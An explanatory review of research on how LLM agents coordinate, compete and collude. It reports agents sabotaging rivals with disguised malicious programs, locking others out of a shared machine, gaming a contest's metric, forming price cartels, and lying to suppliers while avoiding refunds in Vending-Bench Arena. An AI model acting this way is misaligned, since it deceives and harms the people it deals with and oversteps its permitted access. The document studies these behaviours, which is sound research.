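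Privacy can conflict with fairness because if an assistant won't reveal that an appointment is hard to move, the others can't take that into account, and the wrong person may have to reschedule. Among the seven models, DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the most about its users' calendars. When all appointments were equally hard to move, it also had the least avoidable disruption and divided it most fairly. When some appointments were harder to move than others, Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least and still had the least disruption, so good schedules don't always require more disclosure.

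Agents can also concede too much when they act for their users. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, frontier models usually completed a negotiation but often accepted a poor deal or an inconvenient meeting time. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but did not solve the problem.

### Three agents, one program, three languages

All these scenarios have a reasonable compromise. Anthropic also tested a scenario without one, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The program ran on a shared machine, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

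All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, in some cases with malicious programs disguised to look harmless or to look like another agent's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out of the machine.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
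- **Unsettled:** the agents were still in conflict when time ran out.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The software vendor Hyrax says in a blog post about the experiment that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens with the two older models remained unresolved.

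The truce rate measures only how episodes ended, so a higher rate among better models doesn't necessarily mean they behaved better throughout. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. If the other agents had been working for real colleagues, those colleagues would still have lost access for a while.

The skills that help an agent rewrite a program also help it take over a machine. A more capable agent can find a way to lock out its rivals sooner, and its instruction to finish the job gives it a reason to do so. To hold back, it has to consider that the other agents may also be following legitimate instructions, and be willing to stop and ask a person. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals and kept escalating. The Mythos models were better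 at reaching an agreement, but they still sometimes used force first. Anthropic doesn't report whether it trained Mythos 5 for situations like this, so general skill alone may not explain the truces.

Agents that settle a conflict peacefully may still not do what their users wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In other episodes, the agents removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide. This is the better outcome when only the users can say which instruction should be dropped.

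Anthropic does not report running the experiment with agents that had been told in advance what to do if they found someone else working on the same program. The clinic results suggest that a one-sentence instruction could make a large difference, but the group orders suggest that some agents would ignore it.

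## Can agents agree on conventions and pool what they know?

In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, no outcome could satisfy all three users. Groups also face easier problems, where any of several choices works as long as everyone makes the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. An arbitrary shared choice like this is a convention. Agents need conventions for file names, message formats and signals. Agents with different owners may have nobody to set them.

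A group can also agree too easily. If three agents share a wrong belief and a fourth knows a fact that refutes it, the group does better when the fourth speaks up and the others listen.

### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. The journal Science Advances published the study in 2025. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, and the possible names were ten letters. One step of the game works like this:

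1. The harness picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five encounters.
3. Both agents name a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Both agents' memories store the result, and the harness picks a new pair.

The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a larger group. Agents earn nothing for agreement across the group, and they see only their own encounters.

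At first, matches are rare. Several letters are about equally popular for a while, then one spreads until every agent names it. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed on one letter by about round 15, and Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

In a simpler version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. These two habits are enough to explain the agreement. A slightly more common letter produces more matches, so more agents keep it and it becomes even more common.

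### A bias that fresh agents don't show

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, even though all the letters are equally good. The letters that won most often differed between models.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the group settled on A because most of them started with it. But groups also had favourites even when individual agents had no detectable preference. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues offered Llama 3.1 only the letters Q and M and recorded its choices after different histories.

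| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One encounter (average) | 48.7% |
| Two encounters (average) | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but the third is not. The agent responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8% of the time, but this one did so only 45.1% of the time. M therefore turned up in more matches, and most groups settled on it.

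A test that asks a fresh agent for its preference will miss this bias, because the bias lies in how a model responds to certain histories. Researchers can still measure it in a single agent by showing that agent the histories that interaction would produce.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. For four models, they recorded the probability of each word after every possible history (1,365 histories when there are two words and agents remember five encounters). They could then simulate very large groups without running the models again, and the simulations closely matched runs with the actual models.

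The researchers tested 11 pairs of words with a social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Depending on the pair and the model, interaction strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, or created one where they had none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

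Larger groups were also more predictable. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so the model's small asymmetries decide it. A developer could therefore see varied outcomes when testing ten agents and the same outcome nearly every time with a thousand.

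### Can a few agents overturn a convention?

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. Once every agent in a group used the same letter, the researchers added agents that always named the other one. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched letters.

The share of committed agents needed to displace a letter varied widely. With Llama 3, one agent in a group of 48, or 2%, could be enough, while Llama 2 could require 67%. Letters that a model's groups tended to favour were harder to displace. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, but no single figure seems to hold for agents across models, or even across letters.

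### How much comes from training?

The models may have read about experiments like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and said the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, could predict how the game would end across a group. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may just be reproducing published results. They suggest testing models on a completely new game, but doubt the problem can be solved without strict control over the training data.

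In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. If agents rigidly kept the first letter that worked, as GPT-4.1 advised, the group would get stuck, because different pairs start with different letters. Agents following a memorised script towards agreement also wouldn't let a minority overturn it. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established letter even when no committed agents were present.

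The reply is convincing about the bias but less so about the agreement. Llama 3.1 could not have learned from a textbook to prefer M to Q after one particular history. But agents that repeat what worked and switch after a failure will usually converge, and models could have learned those habits from almost any text about cooperation. The direction of the bias also comes from training in a broad sense, since different models settled on different conventions under the same rules. Interaction turns small tendencies into a unanimous choice, but the tendencies themselves come largely from the model. Groups that mix several models would better separate the effects of interaction from those of the model, but both convention studies used groups made up of copies of a single model.

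### A thousand agents and two letters

Agents in the naming game see one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent the whole group instead. The final version appeared in Science Advances in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Half the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". Each turn, one agent, picked at random, sees a list of all the others, under random names, with the opinion each supports. It then says which opinion it wants to support. The prompt gives no reason to prefer either letter and doesn't mention agreement. The agent has no memory and can't see its own previous choice. On average, each agent gets ten turns.

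De Marzo and colleagues randomly swapped the two labels between steps, which removed the effect of a shared bias toward one letter. Any lasting agreement then has to come from agents responding to one another. The swapping matters because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" when the labels were "yes" and "no".

For nearly all of the ten models, one formula described the choices well:

chance of choosing k = ½ × (tanh(β × m) + 1)

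Here m is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z, and tanh is a standard S-shaped function. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% support k, then m is 0.2, and an agent chooses k about 60% of the time when β = 1, which preserves the split, but about 77% of the time when β = 3, which makes the majority grow.

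Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force in a larger group. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent has a small chance of choosing z, roughly e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters stays below about one only if:

β > ½ × ln(N)

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the list grew longer, so each had a group size beyond which agreement became extremely unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

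The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024. The time it reports for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents to agree comes from a single run.

The comparison with people is weak. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* contrasts the limit of 1,000 with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. But nobody gave people the same list and asked them to pick a letter, and a person could presumably match the majority however long the list was. In Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), De Marzo claims more narrowly that the agents have a basic ingredient of coordination but haven't shown that they can work together on complex tasks.

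### When agents need to differ

Copies of one model can also agree without any interaction. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, so two agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same one. In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave agents no subject, several agents across more than one run called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

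This sameness helps when agents need to match, as in the naming game, but causes trouble when they need to differ, as when each new branch in a shared repository needs its own name.

It can also make a whole group change its behavior at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Anthropic had agents play it repeatedly and let them talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If some had defected earlier, the others might have had time to respond.

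In another of Anthropic's examples, agents flooded a job queue, and the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests in one run. The agents' similarity probably made the flood worse, since they all thought of repeating their requests automatically. But even quite different agents would have a reason to flood a queue that rewards whoever asks most often. Anthropic reports no run with mixed models that could separate the two causes. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though whether they would use it depends on their instructions and on the model.

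Sameness also complicates the evidence on price collusion and on shared vocabulary on Moltbook.

### Meeting a stranger

Agents in the naming game have many rounds to learn from their mistakes. In zero-shot coordination, agents developed separately by different people must work together the first time they meet, without talking beforehand. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which they pair these agents, have each one take both roles, and average the scores. This exposes habits that an agent shares with its copies but not with agents developed by others.

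In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this with very simple games so that a failure would be easy to explain. In Cat & Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and makes one move. She can end the game by bailing out, remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal too, turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave the light off. Bob then guesses the animal or bails out. Both players receive the same reward.

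| What happens | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| Alice bails out | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall, Bob names the animal | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice uses the light, Bob reads it correctly | 10 |
| Alice uses the light, Bob reads it wrongly | −10 |
| Alice uses the light, Bob bails out | 0.5 |

Alice loses no points by using the light, but it could mean either animal. If "on" is equally likely to mean cat or dog to Bob, a guess is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 on average. If Bob always guesses, the light beats the guaranteed 5 from removing the wall only when Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob uses the same code. With a stranger, the best policy is therefore for Alice to remove the wall and for Bob to bail out if the light is his only clue.

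The prompt explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it. Most pairs of different models still averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, so it did well with copies of itself. In one episode, it wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but it chose one to avoid the penalty for removing the wall. Its partner, GPT-5.2, called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed wrong.

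Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on, no matter which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy in both roles. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse than Qwen3-14B, even though it has about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many.

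The small models' good result depended partly on the wording, so it doesn't show that they understood the problem better. When the researchers changed "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", or translated the game into German, both models removed the wall less often, although the payoffs were the same.

General ability is a poor guide to how well a model coordinates. With more reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinated less well, because they more often relied on a shared code that didn't exist. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

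Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could now use the light and earn 10. GPT-5.2 mostly stopped removing the wall, doing so in only about 5% of cases, but it turned the light on for both animals. The models acted as if there were an obvious code, but they didn't have a consistent one.

### Hanabi and other games

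Agents made similar mistakes in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Most failures came from conventions that only one player was following. Often the player who received a hint assumed, as experienced players do, that every hinted card was meant to be played, while the player who gave it had meant something else.

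In full Hanabi, pairs of different models do better as the models get stronger. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which Hayler and colleagues cite, the best agents averaged about 15 points out of 25 when software helped them make deductions. Experienced people score above 20, and programs built to play with strangers score above 24. A full game also requires memory and planning, so a stronger model can score higher without being better at guessing a stranger's conventions.

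GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of nine simple games, even when paired with copies of themselves. Agents that wrote a program to play for them usually did worse. Many agents tried to use alphabetical order as a code but disagreed about the order. A common version put "cat" before "dog" and, wrongly, "on" before "off", so it matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with "off". The order of the animals is reversed in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

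As a remedy, the researchers proposed a short set of instructions that all developers could give their agents. An agent following them avoids any signal or division of roles that it could swap for an equally good alternative. With these instructions, agents in Cat & Dog consistently removed the wall. Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, where agents had time to establish a code and benefit from it, the same instructions kept them from doing so, because they took the safe option every round.

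### Facts that only one agent has

A group that shares a language and every convention it needs can still make a bad decision because its members don't combine what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and each member also holds a decisive fact that the others lack.

Suppose four agents have to hire either Ana or Ben. All four know three points in Ana's favour and one in Ben's. Each also knows one more point in Ben's favour that the others don't. All the points are equally important.

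| An agent that knows | Points for Ana | Points for Ben | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own facts | 3 | 2 | Ana |
| One other agent's private fact as well | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Two other agents' private facts as well | 3 | 4 | Ben |
| Everything | 3 | 5 | Ben |

If the agents vote immediately, Ana wins 4–0, although Ben is the better candidate by 5 points to 3. If only one agent shares its private facts, the others will see the candidates as tied at most. At least two agents have to share their private facts, and the others have to believe them, before anyone prefers Ben.

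Anthropic gave groups of agents hidden profiles of this kind, in decisions about hiring, investment and property. The agents talked before they voted, but only the Mythos 5 groups usually reached a majority for the right option. They did so in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models.

If four agents each voted by tossing a coin, the right option would get at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or about 31%. Most of the models did no better than chance or only slightly better, and a group that scored 17% did clearly worse, because the shared facts favoured the wrong answer.

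The vote doesn't show which step failed. An agent may not realise that its private fact matters, may mention it too late, or may mention it and be ignored. Some evidence supports the last possibility. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes a study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, in which models compared the lengths of lines and did similar visual tasks. The models were always right when they answered alone. When the prompt said that a group had chosen the wrong line, they often chose it too, and did so more often when the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than when it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots".

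### One scout that lies

Anthropic's other test shows the danger of making agents more trusting to stop them from ignoring good information from their peers. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. It relies on four scripted scouts, who each report on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

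Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averages all the reports and one that discards a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible result.

Suppose the north route takes 30 minutes and the south route 40. Two honest scouts report 30 minutes for the north route, and the liar reports 90. A listener that trusts everyone averages the three reports, gets 50 minutes, and wrongly goes south. If it ignores the report that disagrees with the others, it gets 30 and goes north.

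The same rule would ruin the hiring decision, where the agent that disagrees with the others may hold the fact they need. Suppose each agent gives its colleagues' private facts a weight w, from 0 for no trust to 1 for full trust. Once everyone has spoken, each agent gives Ben 2 + 3w points and Ana 3, so it chooses Ben only if w is more than one third. Raising w helps the group hire the right person but gives a liar more influence over the choice of route. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both problems.

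An agent can do well in both tests if its trust depends on the evidence. The lying scout repeatedly contradicts others about something they have also seen, while the agent with a private fact adds something the others could not have seen. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, which would be hard to explain if models differed only in how trusting they were.

The route test also gave the listener several decisions over which to identify the liar. Agents that meet only once have no record of earlier decisions to judge by. Anthropic points out that people rely on reputations, courts and peer review to penalize lying and protect a lone honest witness, and that agents don't yet have equivalents.

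## Do agents cooperate, bargain or collude in games and markets?

Reputations and courts matter most when someone can gain by cheating. That temptation arises in social dilemmas, where each individual's interest conflicts with the group's. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 points each | You 0, the other 3 |
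| **You defect** | You 3, the other 0 | 1 point each |

Defecting always earns you one more point, but two defectors get 1 point each instead of 2.

Sellers in a market face the same payoffs when they decide whether to keep prices high. But when they cooperate, customers, who aren't players in the game, pay more. An agent that cooperates easily could therefore benefit others who share a lake with it but harm customers when it sets prices.

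### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, the best-known early experiment on shared resources. Five agents, all copies of one model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but die out if fewer than 5 tons are left.

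If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group can keep fishing indefinitely. If each catches 15 tons, only 25 remain and grow to 50, so the same catch a month later would empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues also ran scenarios with a shared pasture and a polluted river, using the same arithmetic. Each model had 15 runs, five per scenario, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other models in the main comparison had no successful runs. Groups of Llama 3 or Claude 3 Haiku agents used up everything in the first month, which gave each agent 20 tons, while a year of steady fishing would have given each agent 120.

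Even a completely selfish agent should avoid that result, so poor forecasting was probably a large part of the problem. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this question also made the resource last longer.

Agents survived about four months longer on average when their memory included one extra sentence saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues link this to a principle in moral philosophy, asking "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the limit they had failed to work out, so it may have helped them more by sparing them that calculation than by prompting moral reasoning.

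Conversation helped too, as the four most successful models overused the resource by about 22% more without it. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare reduced GPT-4o's successes from 8 of 15 runs to 5, though a difference this small could be luck.

These models are several generations old. The closest recent evidence comes from *Worse Together*, where newer models also managed a shared token budget badly, although that budget, unlike GovSim's resources, doesn't replenish. Paliskara and colleagues point out that GovSim scores agents on their payoff in a game rather than on finishing a job, which is what a real user cares about.

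### Which rules make selfish agents cooperate?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models to find which rules would make cooperation worthwhile. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o, in every possible pairing or group. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma and a traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2.

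When the games had no added rules, the newer models defected almost every time, and GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its own points, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma a player does that by defecting. The result shows that the models understood the game and followed the instruction, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger if nobody had given them that goal.

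Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four rules:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose their move, according to a plan that everyone can read in advance.
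- **Contract:** players can agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

In theory, each of these can support full cooperation. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. With the payoffs above, two players who always cooperate earn 5 × 2 = 10 points each over five rounds. If one player defects at the start and the partner then stops cooperating, the defector earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining four, for a total of 7.

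Even in a single round, a contract can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator has to give that cooperator 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1.

The rules differed greatly in practice. On the scale below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

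| Rule | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. Cooperation rose because models that handled the rules badly, especially GPT-4o, became rare, not because any model learned.

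Reputation worked poorly. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. The fuller version of the reputation system scored lower than the simple one, but their margins of error overlap. Contracts raised the total payoff but divided it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. Each combination of models ran only three times, so these figures for individual models are less reliable than the averages.

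Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could also use such rules to collude against people outside the game. A cartel needs its members to keep their promises to each other, and these rules give them a reason to do so.

### Why rivals should undercut one another

In Bertrand competition, a standard model in economics, sellers offer identical goods and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose four sellers each pay a wholesale price of 10, and 100 customers each want one unit and will pay up to 20. Apart from the wholesale price, these numbers are invented for illustration.

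| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| All four charge 16 | 25 × 6 = 150 each |
| One charges 15.99, the others 16 | 100 × 5.99 = 599 for the cheapest, 0 for the others |
| All four charge 10.01 | 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 each |

At a price of 16, a seller can almost quadruple its profit by charging a penny less. The others then have to charge even less, and the price keeps falling, to customers' benefit, until it is barely above the wholesale cost.

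A price floor of 16 would stop the fall. The sellers would earn a total of 600 per round, all of it from their customers. Any seller could still cheat and take 599 once. But if the others then charged close to cost for the rest of the game, the cheat would have earned about as much by keeping to the floor for four rounds, and more in a longer game. Larger groups find it harder to keep the agreement. With eight sellers, each earns only 75 per round at the floor, so cheating once earns about as much as keeping to the floor for eight rounds.

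Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight AI agents as sellers and a wholesale price of 10. When the sellers could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the sellers had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny.

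### Is matching a price collusion?

There is little doubt that the agents colluded when they had a private channel. They had been told to pursue their own profit, and they reached an agreement that would have raised prices for customers. Matching prices on a public board are harder to judge, because perfect competition also produces identical prices. If all the sellers charge 10.01, for example, their prices match and customers get the best possible deal.

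The sellers may also have chosen the same price without reacting to each other, much as copies of one model chose identical branch names. Customers would still pay too much if that price was high, but a regulator would have no agreement to break up. Running some of the sellers on a different model might restore competition.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to punish a price cut. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so a company that only follows a rival's published price usually breaks no law. Tacit collusion still counts as collusion if the term means coordination, at an outsider's expense, between agents that should act independently. Establishing it requires evidence that prices stayed high and that the agents responded to one another.

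Both are easy to test. A researcher could add a scripted seller that cuts its price, then watch whether the others punish it and later return to the old level. The researcher could also hide the listings board to see what price the model picks when it can't watch its rivals. Anthropic describes the silent matching as collusion, but its account doesn't include the prices the agents reached, the results of any such tests, which models played or how many games they played. There is therefore good evidence that explicit agreement happens, but the evidence for tacit collusion is incomplete.

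### Markets with an agent on each side

In the pricing game, only the sellers were agents. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. They search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use it to measure how much consumers and businesses gain from the market, and how easy the agents are to manipulate. However, the consumers and businesses are synthetic, so no real person can say whether an agent bought the right thing.

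Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and a week to trade on the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The agents wrote their own listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The employees then met and exchanged the items.

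The market ran in four parallel versions, but only one determined who got what. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because this assignment was random, the differences between the models are fairly good evidence of cause and effect.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

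Instructions mattered much less. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices these sellers had named in their interviews. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay significantly less.

The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. Tossing 28 coins would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

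A difference of a few dollars on a second-hand item is easy to overlook, and people may have cared more about which items they got. The same percentage difference on a car or a salary would be easier to notice, but only for someone who knew what a better agent would have achieved. Participants in Project Deal could compare four outcomes, which customers in a real market can't do.

These agents had little reason to behave badly, because they represented colleagues who would meet afterwards and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. Even so, one agent that was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home.

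### A year of vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena gives agents much stronger reasons to misbehave. Andon Labs, the startup that runs the simulation, places all the agents' vending machines at the same location. In the underlying benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. In the Arena, agents can also email, trade with and pay their rivals. According to TechFeed, they know their rivals are AI systems but not which model runs which machine, because the agents have human pseudonyms.

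Only the final bank balance counts, and the prompt tells agents to do whatever it takes to increase it. Several Claude models took this literally:

| Model (2026) | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Organised a cartel | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds |
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Joined cartels | Invented supplier quotes, paid no refunds |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Still present, but less often | No other deception found |
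| Fable 5 (June) | Started the collusion in its match | Lied to a supplier, planned to make a rival dependent on it |
| Opus 5 (July) | Proposed or joined agreements, then broke 11 | Invented supplier quotes, paid almost no refunds |

Opus 4.6, for example, told a supplier that it was an exclusive customer buying more than 500 units a month. Claude World reports that the agent had also been ordering from competitors, and that the lie got it a 40% discount. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes.

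An agent could win in the Arena without lying. GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding its customers. But it also joined price cartels, so price-fixing in this game is not unique to Claude models.

According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the misconduct to two parts of the model's training, one that taught business skills and one that taught it to resist hostile agents. This is plausible, since a model that practises not being cheated also practises seeing others as opponents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8 because it had made the previous model less honest.

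Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that testers found no more lies about refunds and no attempts to control a rival's supplies, but still found price-fixing. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether the arrangement was collusion that someone might report, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they left the agreement.

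Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this is a predictable result of removing the training, because a model that never practises against hostile agents will be more vulnerable to them.

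That may be right, but successive models differ in many ways, and Andon Labs found another cause for part of the decline. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its context, so the harness had to condense it more than twice as often, and the agent lost track of details. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 earned considerably more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

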